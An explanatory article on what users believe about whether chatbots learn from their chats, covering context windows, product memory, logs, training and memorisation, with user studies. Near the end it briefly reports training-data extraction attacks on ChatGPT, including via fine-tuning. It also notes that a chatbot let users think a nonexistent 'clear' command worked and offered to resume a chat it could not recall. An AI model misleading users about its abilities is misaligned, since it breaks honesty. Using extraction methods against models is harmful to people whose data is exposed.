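# What users believe about whether chatbots learn from their conversations

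## Where a message to a chatbot can be kept or learned from

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini answers messages with text from a large language model, a program that has learned the patterns of language from an enormous body of writing. Users disagree about what happens to a message after the chatbot replies. Some think the chatbot learns from every message immediately, while others think it never learns from users at all. Others expect their words to appear in a stranger's chat, or think the chatbot learns only from their approval. Each of these beliefs fits something that chatbots or their makers do. The beliefs conflict largely because a message can leave traces in up to four places, which differ in how long a trace lasts and whose replies it can affect.

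Researchers call such beliefs folk theories, which Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, defines as intuitive, informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act towards it. An engineer can hold a folk theory alongside a correct technical account, because "folk" describes the kind of explanation rather than the person. Research on folk theories predates chatbots. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for the Facebook News Feed and Twitter in a study with 3,375 participants, then used factor analysis to group the metaphors into underlying theories.

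A mental model is one person's picture of how a system works. Researchers usually study it through interviews or drawings. A participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that a chatbot's memory "can only be maintained in the same dialogue window". People who believe this open a new chat to reset a chatbot that is stuck on a bad instruction.

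### What people mean by "learn"

If a user says ChatGPT has learned her dog's name and an engineer replies that it has learned nothing, the two may still agree on the facts. The engineer means that the model's weights, the numbers set during training, haven't changed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, also equates learning with a change to the weights. By that standard, praising a chatbot during a chat doesn't teach it anything.

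Users who say a chatbot learns from their conversations are using the word in an ordinary sense, as OpenAI does when it tells customers that ChatGPT draws on past chats "to learn about your interests and preferences". In practice, this means the service may add information from old conversations to new ones. Specialists use the word broadly too. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* applies the term "continual learning" to stored memories, to software agents that revise their own instructions, and to updated weights. Chatbots' own output adds to the confusion. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) considers a chatbot that tells its user "I have learned a lot from this conversation", although the underlying model does no such learning in real time.

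It helps to ask how a message is stored, because that doesn't require settling what "learn" means. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes any memory by its location, how long it lasts, how information gets in and out, and what control someone has over it.

### How a model gets its weights, and what a reply does to them

Training is any process that changes the weights. It begins with pretraining, which OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first the model's guesses are close to random. The training program compares each guess with the word that really came next and shifts the weights slightly, so that this word would have scored higher. If θ stands for all the weights, the error on one token (a word or a piece of a word) is

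$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid \text{text before it})$$

and a basic training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) gives the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small step size. A model that gives "right" a probability of 1 in 100 has an error of about 4.6 on that token. At 1 in 2 the error is about 0.7. In practice the program averages over many tokens per step and repeats the step a huge number of times; according to OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, the company's datasets run to trillions of tokens. Public web pages supply much of this text, but OpenAI also lists information from its users among its sources.

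Pretraining produces a model that predicts text but is poor at conversation. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers and people's preferences between answers. Developers often apply these preferences through a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Lin warns against picturing post-training as a removable filter on a neutral core, because it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. A person's judgement of an answer can therefore change the weights, just as a text can.

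After training, the weights stay fixed during ordinary use. For each reply, the software around the model assembles one long input from the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and sometimes retrieved documents or notes. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the input, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The calculation uses θ without changing it, and the software doesn't compare the output with a right answer or take the training step. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, likens the model to a stateless function, which turns input into output and keeps nothing. Willison also quotes an Anthropic engineer, who says that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same model file, which never changes.

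The model behind a chatbot computes nothing between turns. It can still follow a long conversation because it receives the whole conversation again at every turn, as *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, explains in its technical primer.

Companies have reasons not to update a chatbot's weights continuously. New training tends to overwrite what a network already holds, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and Transformer adds that hostile users could easily steer a model that updated itself on everyone's feedback. But people use other systems every day that do update quickly. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender for the streaming service Yandex Music that takes in plays, skips and likes and delivers updated weights with a median delay of 45 minutes. Someone who has seen a music stream adjust to her taste has decent reason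 to expect the same of a chatbot.

The software company Cursor has a coding model that comes fairly close to learning from conversations as they happen. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor gathers billions of tokens from people's sessions with the model, converts their responses into reward signals, computes new weights, tests them and releases the result, as often as every five hours. Such signals can come from explicit feedback, a deliberate judgement like a thumbs-up, or from implicit feedback, which a company infers from behaviour such as rephrasing a question. The update is still a separate job on pooled data, and the old weights produce every reply until the new ones replace them.

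As of November 2026, engineers still normally train a model once, freeze it and deploy it, according to *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's experiment, however, an open model with 27 billion parameters had access to its own weights and tools for editing them, which a model in an ordinary chat does not have. One of the edits made the open model 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen.

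### One message in four places

Lin sorts what people call a chatbot's memory into three kinds. Parametric memory is what the weights hold, a lossy compression of the training data. Contextual memory is the text the model is currently given as input. External memory is whatever the product stores outside the model, such as logs, user profiles and documents. Lin blames much of the confusion about "learning from chats" on treating these as the same thing. External memory needs a further division between product memory, which consists of notes or past chats that the service inserts into the same user's later conversations, and the conversation log, which is the provider's stored record of a chat. The two serve different purposes, but they can overlap because a service can use stored chats as product memory.

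Suppose a user writes: "My dog is called Bruno. He has stopped eating his dry food. What should I try?"

Her message first goes into the context window, the text that the model can read when it generates a reply. When she asks ten minutes later what she might cook for him, the answer mentions Bruno by name because the service has sent the earlier message along with the new one. If the conversation outgrows the window, its opening may drop out, and the chatbot can lose the name even though she can still scroll up and read it. The text is available to her and to the company whose servers process it, but not to other users' chats. *Existential Conversations*, from 2024, describes each conversation as insulated from all others, including the same person's, though the claim about the same person's chats holds less well now. Willison's advice from the same year, that a new chat clears the slate,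 is still true of the model, but products often carry information over from earlier chats.

Product memory lets a chatbot use details from earlier conversations. With this feature on, the service might save a note that a user has a dog named Bruno, or look up the old chat when it seems relevant. If she asks for holiday ideas in a new conversation a month later, the service can add the note to the context window, and the reply may suggest places that take dogs. In ChatGPT, a saved memory lasts until the user deletes it, but details the service draws from past chats can change over time. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can review some of this information on a summary page, though the summary may leave things out.

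With this kind of memory, the note about Bruno stays within her account. Similarly, according to University of Sydney (2025) guidance, a user who corrects a chatbot does not correct it for anyone else. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that the background a user has shared can carry over when one model replaces another. Since the new model has different weights, this suggests that the note is stored outside them.

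The message is also kept in the conversation log. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a regular chat stays there until the user deletes it, then disappears from her view at once and from the company's systems within 30 days. OpenAI makes exceptions for chats it has already separated from the account and for security or legal obligations. Anthropic gives the same 30-day period for deleted Claude chats, but if a user allows training on her data, it may keep a de-identified version in its training pipelines for up to five years. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a temporary chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Willison points out that any log carries some risk of exposure through a security breach, whatever the provider intends.

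A log entry does not affect anyone's replies while it is only stored, but it can become training material. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information to improve its models while the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Users can opt out by switching it off, which keeps their chats out of future training. Product memory and training are separate mechanisms, but a note about Bruno saved in memory could in principle be used for training.

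The last place a message can end up is the model's weights, and it may never get there. The company would have to include the chat in a training set, run the training and release the resulting model, which *Existential Conversations* says happens weeks or months after the conversation. OpenAI says that its models keep no copies of their training data and only adjust their weights to reflect patterns. This seems right for the typical case, in which the message about Bruno would probably leave only a minute shift in how the model handles questions about fussy dogs. But it is not always true. Lin notes that language models can reproduce snippets of their training text, especially boilerplate and famous passages. This is called memorisation, which means that the weights store a text closely enough for the model to produce it again. One sentence about one dog is unlikely to be memorised, though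 its obscurity does not rule this out.

Nobody can look up the sentence in the model's weights; it would be visible only in the model's output. But everyone who uses the model gets replies from the same weights, so of the four places, only this one could let her message affect strangers without further copying or sharing. The effect would last as long as that model, or a successor built on it, remained in use.

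### Where the folk theories part

People who agree that chatbots "use" what they type can still disagree about whether sending a message changes anything. Lin describes some people who treat the chatbot as an ever-growing diary and others who think it generates each reply in isolation, with the interface only making the conversation seem continuous. Those who think something does change may disagree about where. Some interviewees in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) saw user input as training data and some saw it as an indicator of quality, which are different ideas of what reaches the model.

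They may also disagree about whether the chatbot would use what she told it during the reply, at the start of her next chat, or after a new model is released many months later. And they may disagree about whose chats would be affected. One of those interviewees believed that users' conversations would go into ChatGPT's knowledge base, in which case other users could soon get information about Bruno. A user who knows only about the memory feature would expect that information to be used only in the chats of the person who shared it.

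Whether she can undo this depends on where the message was kept or learned from. A new chat gives her a fresh context window. Removing Bruno from ChatGPT's product memory takes more work, because deleting the original chat does not necessarily delete a separate saved memory, and the option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to him without erasing the source. How long the log is kept depends on the provider's retention periods. She has no setting for removing a chat from weights already trained on it, and deleting the log does not change them. Removing one conversation's influence would require either a model trained without it or unlearning, which is the attempt to remove particular data's influence from a model after training.

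## The opposite views that a chatbot learns as it talks and that it never learns

Some people believe that whatever they type changes a chatbot immediately, while others believe that nothing they type changes it at all. Both groups can cite their own experience with chatbots, so neither belief comes simply from not reading the documentation.

### Why people think a chatbot learns at once

Suppose someone is practising a card game with a chatbot and explains that, in her family, twos are wild. The next play it suggests ignores this. She points out the mistake, the chatbot apologises, and for the next half hour every suggestion treats twos as wild. If a child had done the same, people would say the child had learned the rule. The chatbot follows the rule because her correction is still in its context window, but she can see only that it got the rule right after she corrected it.

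People seem to think they can correct a chatbot's wrong answers by talking to it. For CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, a study of how people in the US and India use chatbots to follow the news, researchers watched interviewees gently chide a chatbot until it corrected or clarified its output. The interviewees were much less patient with mistakes in news articles, which can't respond to them. They also talked about what chatbots "know" and "think", sometimes as shorthand and sometimes in a way that added to their confusion. The study didn't establish whether any of them expected a correction to last beyond the chat.

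Corrections may also be satisfying in themselves. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages donated by 36 undergraduates. ChatGPT's apologies were the strongest predictor of a student using it more the following week, ahead of every measure of completed tasks. This is a correlation in a small group, and it doesn't show what the students thought had happened inside ChatGPT. Still, people expect someone who has learned from a mistake to apologise and then give a better answer.

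The impression that a chatbot learns as it talks gets stronger when a product recalls earlier chats. Someone who mentions a nut allergy in March and gets a nut-free recipe in a new conversation in May has good evidence that the chatbot kept what she told it, whether or not the model's weights changed.

The belief that chatbots learn as they talk has some basis in history, because a few older ones did. ELIZA (1966), the first chatbot, did not learn. It matched a user's sentence against fixed rules and turned part of it into a question. Jabberwacky, which the programmer Rollo Carpenter released to the public in 1997, built up its knowledge from its own conversations. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (Pereira, Coheur and colleagues, 2016) reports that Carpenter used it to create a character called George in 2005 "in a smallish number of hours, just by chatting". Carpenter's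 later bot, Cleverbot, reached far more people, and its website showed 88,015 people talking to it when Pereira and colleagues looked in February 2015. Cleverbot also "learns from people", and users could rate its answers on a five-step scale from awful to great, but the researchers found no account of how it learned.

The best-known example is Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 as a bot that would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Microsoft withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist abuse. Tay is weaker evidence of learning than its reputation implies, since some of the worst posts were phrases that users had told it to repeat, which requires no learning. But people remember Tay as a chatbot that strangers taught to be racist in less than a day, and anyone who remembers it that way would need a reason to think that today's chatbots work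 differently.

The field's vocabulary may add to this. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study laypeople's folk theories about chatbots. Participants built their theories partly by interpreting terms like "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own chats, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. Each of these could lead to a belief in instant learning, although that link is a guess and not one of the study's findings. For example, "machine learning" sounds like something a machine is doing now, not something that was mostly finished before the product went on sale.

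A few people go further and think a chatbot gets its information only from what users type into it. One interviewee in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) believed this about ChatGPT. Several others in the same study believed, more accurately, that it draws on large amounts of internet data.

### Why people think a chatbot never learns

In 2024, the programmer Willison made the best technical case against the view that a chatbot learns as it talks. He argued that the model computes each reply afresh from fixed weights and whatever text it receives, and carries nothing over from one reply to the next. He thought the belief in instant learning was natural because people constantly update what they know during a conversation, and computers have better memories than people, so people expect a computer that converses to remember everything.

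Willison had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT in the hope of training a better bot, and he tells them that they were wasting their time. He also warns people not to expect a model run on their own computer to gradually learn from them. A local model is stored as a file on the user's disk. She could chat with it every day for a year, and the file would be identical at the end unless she ran a separate training program.

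Willison calls ChatGPT's memory feature "a relatively simple prompting trick". On his account, the feature is consistent with the view that a chatbot never learns as it talks, because saved notes only add to the text the model works from.

This is a strong argument about what happens during a conversation, but it doesn't show that a company never learns from its users, and Willison doesn't claim that it does. He writes that nobody can confidently promise people that ChatGPT doesn't train on their input, because providers' terms often allow them to use customers' chats to improve their models, and providers say little about how they do it. He guesses that they don't simply add every chat to the next training run, since they have reasons to avoid low-quality text and private details.

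Most people who think that chatbots don't learn have probably never come across this argument, but they may have noticed that they keep having to explain themselves. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in the Edge browser. The students had used other chatbots or voice assistants, but not Copilot. They thought aloud while looking up the benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planning a day out, then answered questions about how they thought Copilot worked.

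Participants often complained that Copilot didn't "know them". One compared it with TikTok, which tracks the videos she interacts with and the places she follows, whereas with Copilot "you have to plug in the information for it to be personalised to you". Participants tended to call what TikTok does an "algorithm" and to reserve "AI" for chatbots, the reverse of what engineering vocabulary might suggest, since the chatbot was the one that seemed not to learn. Several named Bard, Google's old name for Gemini, among the chatbots they had used, so the interviews probably took place in 2023 or 2024. People who now use a chatbot with memory might complain less.

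### Does the same question get the same answer?

Participants in the same study commonly believed that Copilot would give the same response if they asked a question again later, as long as its sources hadn't changed. They expected different wording to produce a different answer. One thought the answers might be the same "if I asked the questions exactly the same way".

This belief follows from most of them picturing Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results. Such a system's answers can change as web pages change, without it learning anything from the person asking. Seymour and colleagues point out that this picture is surprisingly close to how Copilot works, since it bases its replies on Bing search results. Copilot also displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while participants waited, which gave them a fairly strong clue that it was running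 a search.

But fixed weights and unchanged sources don't guarantee an identical reply. The software usually picks each next word partly at random from the likely ones. Suppose that at some point in a reply one word has a probability of 0.6 and another has 0.4. If the software chooses in those proportions, two runs of the same question will agree at that point with probability

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

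If a reply involves ten such choices, two runs have about a 1 in 700 chance (0.52¹⁰) of agreeing on all of them. The substance varies much less than the wording, and a question with one short, well-known answer may get the same reply every time. Developers can also reduce the randomness.

A user who gets two different answers to the same question can't infer that the chatbot learned something in between. But if the second answer is better, it will look as if the chatbot did learn, especially if she complained about the first.

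Some of the 20 students thought that Copilot's answers depended on web sources, but one thought that they depended on other users' reactions. This participant believed that other people had asked similar questions and marked the answers as good or bad, and that Copilot could "self-teach itself" which answers were popular.

### Four ways of picturing ChatGPT's memory

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* provides the most detailed evidence on what people think a chatbot keeps. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up stored text and adding it to the model's input.) Shuning Zhang and colleagues interviewed 18 Chinese users, most of them young students, mainly about ChatGPT's memory feature. They identified four mental models but don't say how many people held each one.

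In the first model, memory is a temporary buffer that belongs to a single chat. One participant said that it "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". The researchers attribute this model to "a substantial group" and treat it as a misconception. It correctly describes the context window, and it was also a good description of ChatGPT as a whole until OpenAI introduced the memory feature. Some of these people may have learned how ChatGPT worked and not noticed when it changed.

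The buffer model also explains some participants' experiences well. One participant was trying to revise some code, but the chatbot kept returning to their first requirement, and the only way out was to "start a completely new environment". Other experiences are harder to explain with this model. A doctoral student working on combustion believed that memory lasted only within one window, yet complained that old questions about combustion turned up later in unrelated course material. This could have happened inside one very long chat, or the student could have been describing memory that carried over between chats, which the buffer model rules out.

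In the second view, memory is an extension of the chatbot's core training. People who held this view imagined the chatbot adding their conversations to the knowledge it got from its original training data. One participant described a system "built upon the original training data" that collects new information and then trains further. Another asked whether memory meant relabelling past chats and training the model on them.

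The participant reasonably described how old chats can become training material, but wrongly supposed that this is also how ChatGPT remembers a user's preferences the following week. Someone who makes this connection believes, in effect, that the chatbot learns as it talks. She will take every sign of product memory as proof that training has already happened, and may worry that other users can now get at what she wrote.

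In the third model, memory comes from active processing. Shuning Zhang and colleagues found this model most often among people with some technical exposure. One participant thought that the system added the earlier dialogue to each new question, which they called "the stacking of text content". Another thought that the chatbot wrote its own summary of what people typed. A third imagined it picking out the points worth remembering and storing them in a separate "memory", perhaps because the user had told it to remember something. The stacking account describes the context window almost exactly, and the last account is close to how saved memories work in ChatGPT. Each participant had correctly worked out one part of the system but used it to explain memory in general.

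Participants in the fourth category had no real model of how ChatGPT's memory works. One said, "I don't know how it works," and another wasn't sure whether ChatGPT had a memory function at all. A participant who worked on AI research had never used the feature. Another thought it was a way to upload a document and get output suited to the user's preferences.

A single participant could give more than one of these four kinds of explanation. For example, someone could talk about neural networks and large-scale training, which the researchers classed as active processing, and then admit to being unclear about the specifics, which they classed as lack of understanding. The researchers acknowledge that participants mixed up different kinds of memory during the interviews. The study shows that these mental models exist, but its participants were too few and too young to show how common the models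 are among ChatGPT's users.

One participant's comments suggest that people can hope a chatbot never learns, as well as believe it. This participant rejected the memory feature and wanted each use of the model to be independent. The users who complained that Copilot didn't know them wanted roughly the opposite.

### Users who expected a memory that wasn't there

People interviewed about how a chatbot remembers things may never have thought about it before, and may make up an answer on the spot. Chat logs show what people assume when no researcher is asking. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for such assumptions in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations come from a free website that ran on OpenAI's models and had no accounts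 or memory feature, so any user who expected it to recall an earlier session was wrong.

The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code, then read the ones the models flagged. After they removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained. In 450 of these, the user's request presupposed an ability the chatbot lacked. The most common was reading a web page, in 221 conversations. Users expected the chatbot to remember things across chats in only eight conversations.

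In one of the eight, a person asked to be reminded of a "system message that I passed on to you earlier". Another person wanted to finish some code that "you and i were working on earlier" and, after several confused replies, objected, "no, i gave you the script already". A third said that a laptop had died in the middle of a conversation about physics. The chatbot offered to continue the conversation, which would have encouraged the belief that it remembered what had been said.

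Eight out of 754 is about 1%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of users who expect to be remembered. The 754 conversations were selected in a way that favoured misconceptions, and the screening could have missed some. More importantly, most people have no reason to mention an earlier chat when they start a new one, so someone could expect a chatbot to remember everything and leave no sign of it in the log. The count could also be too high, because one of the eight only asked "do you remember our last convo?", which is how a person might find out whether a chatbot has memory. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe what they counted as a proxy for misconceptions.

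They deliberately left out people who referred to an old conversation and pasted the relevant parts into the new one. Those users apparently understood that the chatbot needed the text again, and they did what Willison would advise, whether or not they could have explained why.

Two other findings bear on the buffer model. In five conversations, users tried to wipe the chatbot's memory with a command, usually by typing "clear". They seem to have known that earlier text could affect later replies, but not that the usual way to remove it is to open a new chat. The chatbot never told them that the command didn't exist, and all five carried on, usually with a new task. They may have believed that the command had worked.

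In six more conversations, users asked for code that worked with the "latest" version of some software, as if the model's knowledge were up to date. The researchers call this misconception "continuous training". The label may be too specific, because a user who thought the chatbot could search the web would have asked for the same thing.

The researchers also wanted to look for people who were surprised to get different answers to the same question. They couldn't find clear evidence of this, largely because few users repeated a prompt. If that is typical, the belief that a repeated question gets the same answer would survive because people don't often test it.

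Whether a belief is a misconception also depends on the product and the date. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about running code, which some versions of ChatGPT could do and others couldn't, and it applies to memory too. The person who wanted to continue yesterday's script was wrong about the WildChat site, but might be right about ChatGPT today.

### What surveys have asked instead

Surveys have covered related questions but have not measured how many people believe that chatbots learn in real time.

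In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and weighted the results to represent the country. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a re-analysis of their data, reports the answers to a question about how AI systems learn to write. Only 39% of respondents picked the best answer on offer, that AI had taken in a vast quantity of writing, including books and web pages. Another 33% thought that "programmers wrote down rules for how to write", and 23% that "people typed in answers to millions of questions".

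The other question was about what AI does when it responds to a prompt:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A human in the background writes the answer | 6% |

These answers don't show which of the two folk theories a person holds. A chatbot that follows a script sounds like one that never learns, and a database sounds like something users could add to, but programmers could keep revising a script in response to what people type, and a database could stay fixed. Even the correct answer, that a chatbot guesses the next word, is compatible with both theories, since such a system could in principle update itself after every chat. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing the correct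 answer, so frequent use doesn't seem to teach people much about how chatbots work.

In *GenAI-101*, Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi (2025) gave 568 American undergraduates 14 questions about generative AI in the spring of 2024. The topics included how a model generates text and how someone could make it forget data, but not whether it learns from its users. The students also rated how likely a chatbot was to get various tasks right. Among those who mainly used ChatGPT-3.5, 44% thought it would probably know who had won the 2024 Super Bowl, although its training data stopped in 2023 and it had no internet access.

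Students may have given that answer because they believed ChatGPT learns continuously, because they believed it searches the web, or because they hadn't thought about dates at all. The study gives some reason to favour the web-search explanation. When Rismanchian and colleagues grouped the students by their answers, one group, 28% of the students, tended to say that models search the data available to them and had very high expectations of what chatbots could do.

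No representative figure has yet been found for how many adults, students or children believe that chatbots learn in real time. A good survey question would have to avoid the ambiguous word "learn", or at least explain it. It could describe someone who tells a chatbot a made-up fact, and ask where that fact might come up again: later in the same chat, in that person's next chat, in a stranger's chat the same day, or in a stranger's chat after the company releases a new model.

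### What each view leaves out

People who believe in instant learning would expect the fact to come up in all four situations. They are right about the same chat, as long as the fact is still in the context window, and they may be right about the next chat if the product has memory. They are wrong about the stranger's chat on the same day. They overlook the conversation log, which stores messages before any training. A message in the log may never be used for training. Someone who doesn't know about this stage will naturally suppose that a message goes straight into the model.

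People who believe that chatbots never learn are right that a conversation doesn't change the model's weights or what the chatbot tells a stranger that day. Those who think every new chat starts from nothing overlook memory features. Willison's version of the argument allows for memory by treating saved notes as extra input. People who conclude from the fixed weights that nothing they type will ever matter also overlook the chat log, which the company may use to train the model's successor.

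Two friends could test most of this themselves. One tells a chatbot that her street has a festival called Lantern Thursday, and an hour later the other asks the same chatbot about Lantern Thursday from his own account. The chatbot will almost certainly say it doesn't know or make up an answer, which is good evidence that it doesn't instantly learn something for all users when one user mentions it. To find out whether next year's model has learned about the festival, he would have to ask again after its release.

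## The views that a model learns users' words, or only whether they were satisfied

People who expect a chatbot to improve because of its users can disagree about what it learns from them. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT for help with a short story. She may think that OpenAI will train its next model on the story, in which case her plot could turn up in a stranger's chat. Or she may think that OpenAI only learns whether she liked the help, in which case the plot probably couldn't reach anyone else.

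### Nineteen users in the summer of 2023

The most direct evidence about these two views is several years old. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 people for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* in July and August 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and had no memory feature. Eighteen used ChatGPT and one used Bing's chatbot, most of them at least once a week. The researchers kept the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid mainly attracting people who worried about it. Each participant brought at least three conversations to discuss, then drew a diagram of what they thought happened to their messages.

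Eight participants thought the system used their messages to judge how satisfied they were, and gradually learned to give more answers like the ones people rated highly. Some thought a message also worked like an index entry, so that when someone else asked a similar question, the system could find an earlier answer that users had liked.

Ten participants saw their input as training data that could affect later replies. The remaining participant called ChatGPT a black box and said she had never thought about how it worked. The researchers put her in neither group.

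Of the ten, eight expected their words to change a model that everyone shares, and two expected them to change a personal model. One of these two had noticed that ChatGPT's answers got much better over the course of a conversation, which the context window would explain. The other didn't want to share her account because she thought other people's messages would spoil the model's training. But she also worried that ChatGPT would use her fiction as inspiration for other people, which a purely personal model couldn't do. She seems to have thought of the model as personal when considering her account and as shared when considering her writing.

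A technical background made little difference to which view people held. Four of the eight people in the quality-indicator group had one, as did five of the ten in the training-data group. There is more of a pattern when these views are set against what the same people thought about how a chatbot writes a reply:

| How the participant thought a chatbot writes a reply | Input shows quality | Input is training data | Neither |
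|---|---|---|---|
| By some process they couldn't describe, "magic" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| By searching the web or a database and combining the results | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| By predicting one word after another | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Not classified | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the six people who knew that a chatbot predicts one word after another also thought that their input was training data. Six people are too few to establish a link, but one is plausible, because someone who knows that a model's replies come from patterns in text has a reason to ask where the text came from.

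### Why people don't expect a rating to leak

The quality-indicator view is partly right. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues point out that it resembles how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using people's judgements of answers. But a company can't learn much from a thumbs-up without the user's question and the answer she liked, and a later model may memorise some of that text.

People who believe that a company learns only whether the user was satisfied with a chat have no reason to worry about leaks, because on that view the chat's contents can't reach anyone else. One participant couldn't see how ChatGPT could use a zip code from her prompt in a future reply.

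Some versions of the quality-indicator view imply that personal details could leak, though the people who held them may not have noticed this. One woman thought that human reviewers might label old answers as good or bad and decide whether the system could reuse them. If ChatGPT worked like this, a popular answer that mentioned her home town could be shown word for word to a stranger. She wasn't worried about ChatGPT revealing her weight, but only because she had given it a false number.

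Only three of the 19 participants mentioned memorisation before the researchers asked about it. All three were in the training-data group, as one would expect if the quality-indicator view makes leaks hard to imagine. However, if three people were drawn at random from the 18 whom the researchers classified, all three would come from that group about 15% of the time:

$$\frac{10}{18}\times\frac{9}{17}\times\frac{8}{16}\approx 0.15$$

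The researchers then explained memorisation to the other 16. Four were surprised and became more concerned, and three of those said they might change what they shared. Most of the rest stayed calm. Eight thought they hadn't shared anything sensitive, or that nobody could connect it to them. Three found the risk too abstract, including one who said, "I haven't seen this kind of news before." She also thought strangers couldn't tell whether a leaked detail was true.

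Believing that their input is used for training didn't make people anxious either. One man said that ChatGPT might use his data "as an output for somebody else", but he wasn't concerned, because he didn't think he had shared anything sensitive.

### Why people fear for their ideas

Three participants feared that someone would take their ideas. The woman who wrote fiction hesitated to ask ChatGPT to review her short stories because she thought it might use them to produce new work without crediting her. A man with an unpublished paper let ChatGPT proofread only a sentence or a few at a time, so that it couldn't give the whole paper to other people before publication. Another man thought that OpenAI's employees might read his business idea and steal it. This last fear is about the conversation log, so it would be just as reasonable if OpenAI never trained on chats.

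Five participants said that company policies or non-disclosure agreements made them careful with work data. Employers could have such rules because they worry about training, a breach of the provider's servers or breaking a contract with a client, so the rules aren't evidence that employers expected a model to repeat their secrets.

The man with the unpublished paper was concerned because of an experience with Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types. When he first installed it, he entered a classmate's name and it filled in the classmate's school ID. "It's very terrible," he told the researchers, who describe this as a memorisation leak. They may well be right, since he recognised the number as correct and it is unlikely to have been a lucky guess. But code assistants also read files that the programmer has open, and the ID might have been in one of them. Even if the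 number came from the model's weights, the model could have learned it from code published online rather than from another user's session.

By July 2025, a TikTok video about the fear of idea theft had 3 million views and nearly 4,000 comments, according to The Mary Sue's *'Imagine picking up a book in a bookstore…'*. In the video, a woman imagines telling ChatGPT "all your business", after which it offers her story to a stranger who wants an idea for a book. One viewer wrote that "it's definitely happening", in a comment that had 90,000 likes. Another joked that ChatGPT had promised to keep their conversation secret.

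These people may understand how chats become training material and still reasonably worry. A writer, for example, can't easily know how likely a model is to store her story and then produce it for someone else.

### How a model comes to memorise a text

A model can usually get better at predicting the next token in a training text by learning a general pattern. A model that has seen many recipes can give "oven" a high probability after "preheat the" without storing any particular recipe. But no pattern will help it predict a student's ID number. It can get much better at predicting that number only if its weights change to favour those digits after the student's name.

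If a model has been given some opening text c, the probability that it continues with an exact passage of n tokens is the product of the probabilities of each token:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_i \mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If a model gives each correct token in a 20-token sentence a probability of 0.5, it will reproduce the whole sentence about once in a million attempts. At 0.99 per token, it will do so about 82% of the time. A model can therefore be quite good at predicting a writer's sentence and still almost never reproduce it.

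One training step usually changes these probabilities only slightly, but the changes add up if the same passage comes up a hundred times. Larger models also tend to memorise more of the same data, since they have more weights available for details that don't fit a general pattern.

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing repeated text. OpenAI says in *privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) that it takes steps to find and remove duplicates from its pretraining data. Such filters work best on exact copies. If a novelist pastes 20 slightly different drafts of a chapter into separate chats, and all the drafts end up in a training set, a filter might treat them as 20 separate texts.

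Each example may carry a higher risk in post-training than in pretraining, because post-training datasets are much smaller and developers often train on them more than once. The pretraining data for OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, takes up 22.4 terabytes, while the first stage of post-training uses 939,000 examples.

### What researchers have got out of models

In 2023 a team from Google spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 passages that it had memorised word for word, according to The Mary Sue. This showed that the chatbot could repeat its training text, but not that any of the text came from users' chats.

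Ordinary users are unlikely to see such text by accident. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) notes that models trained to behave like chatbots tend not to produce training data under standard extraction methods, though they may still contain it. Javi Rando, a researcher whose work the paper describes, used OpenAI's public programming interface to fine-tune ChatGPT, which means training it a little further on new examples. The altered model then produced pieces of *New York Times* articles. ChatGPT had already memorised these before the fine-tuning, which only made them easier to extract. People using the normal version of ChatGPT were not talking to the altered model.

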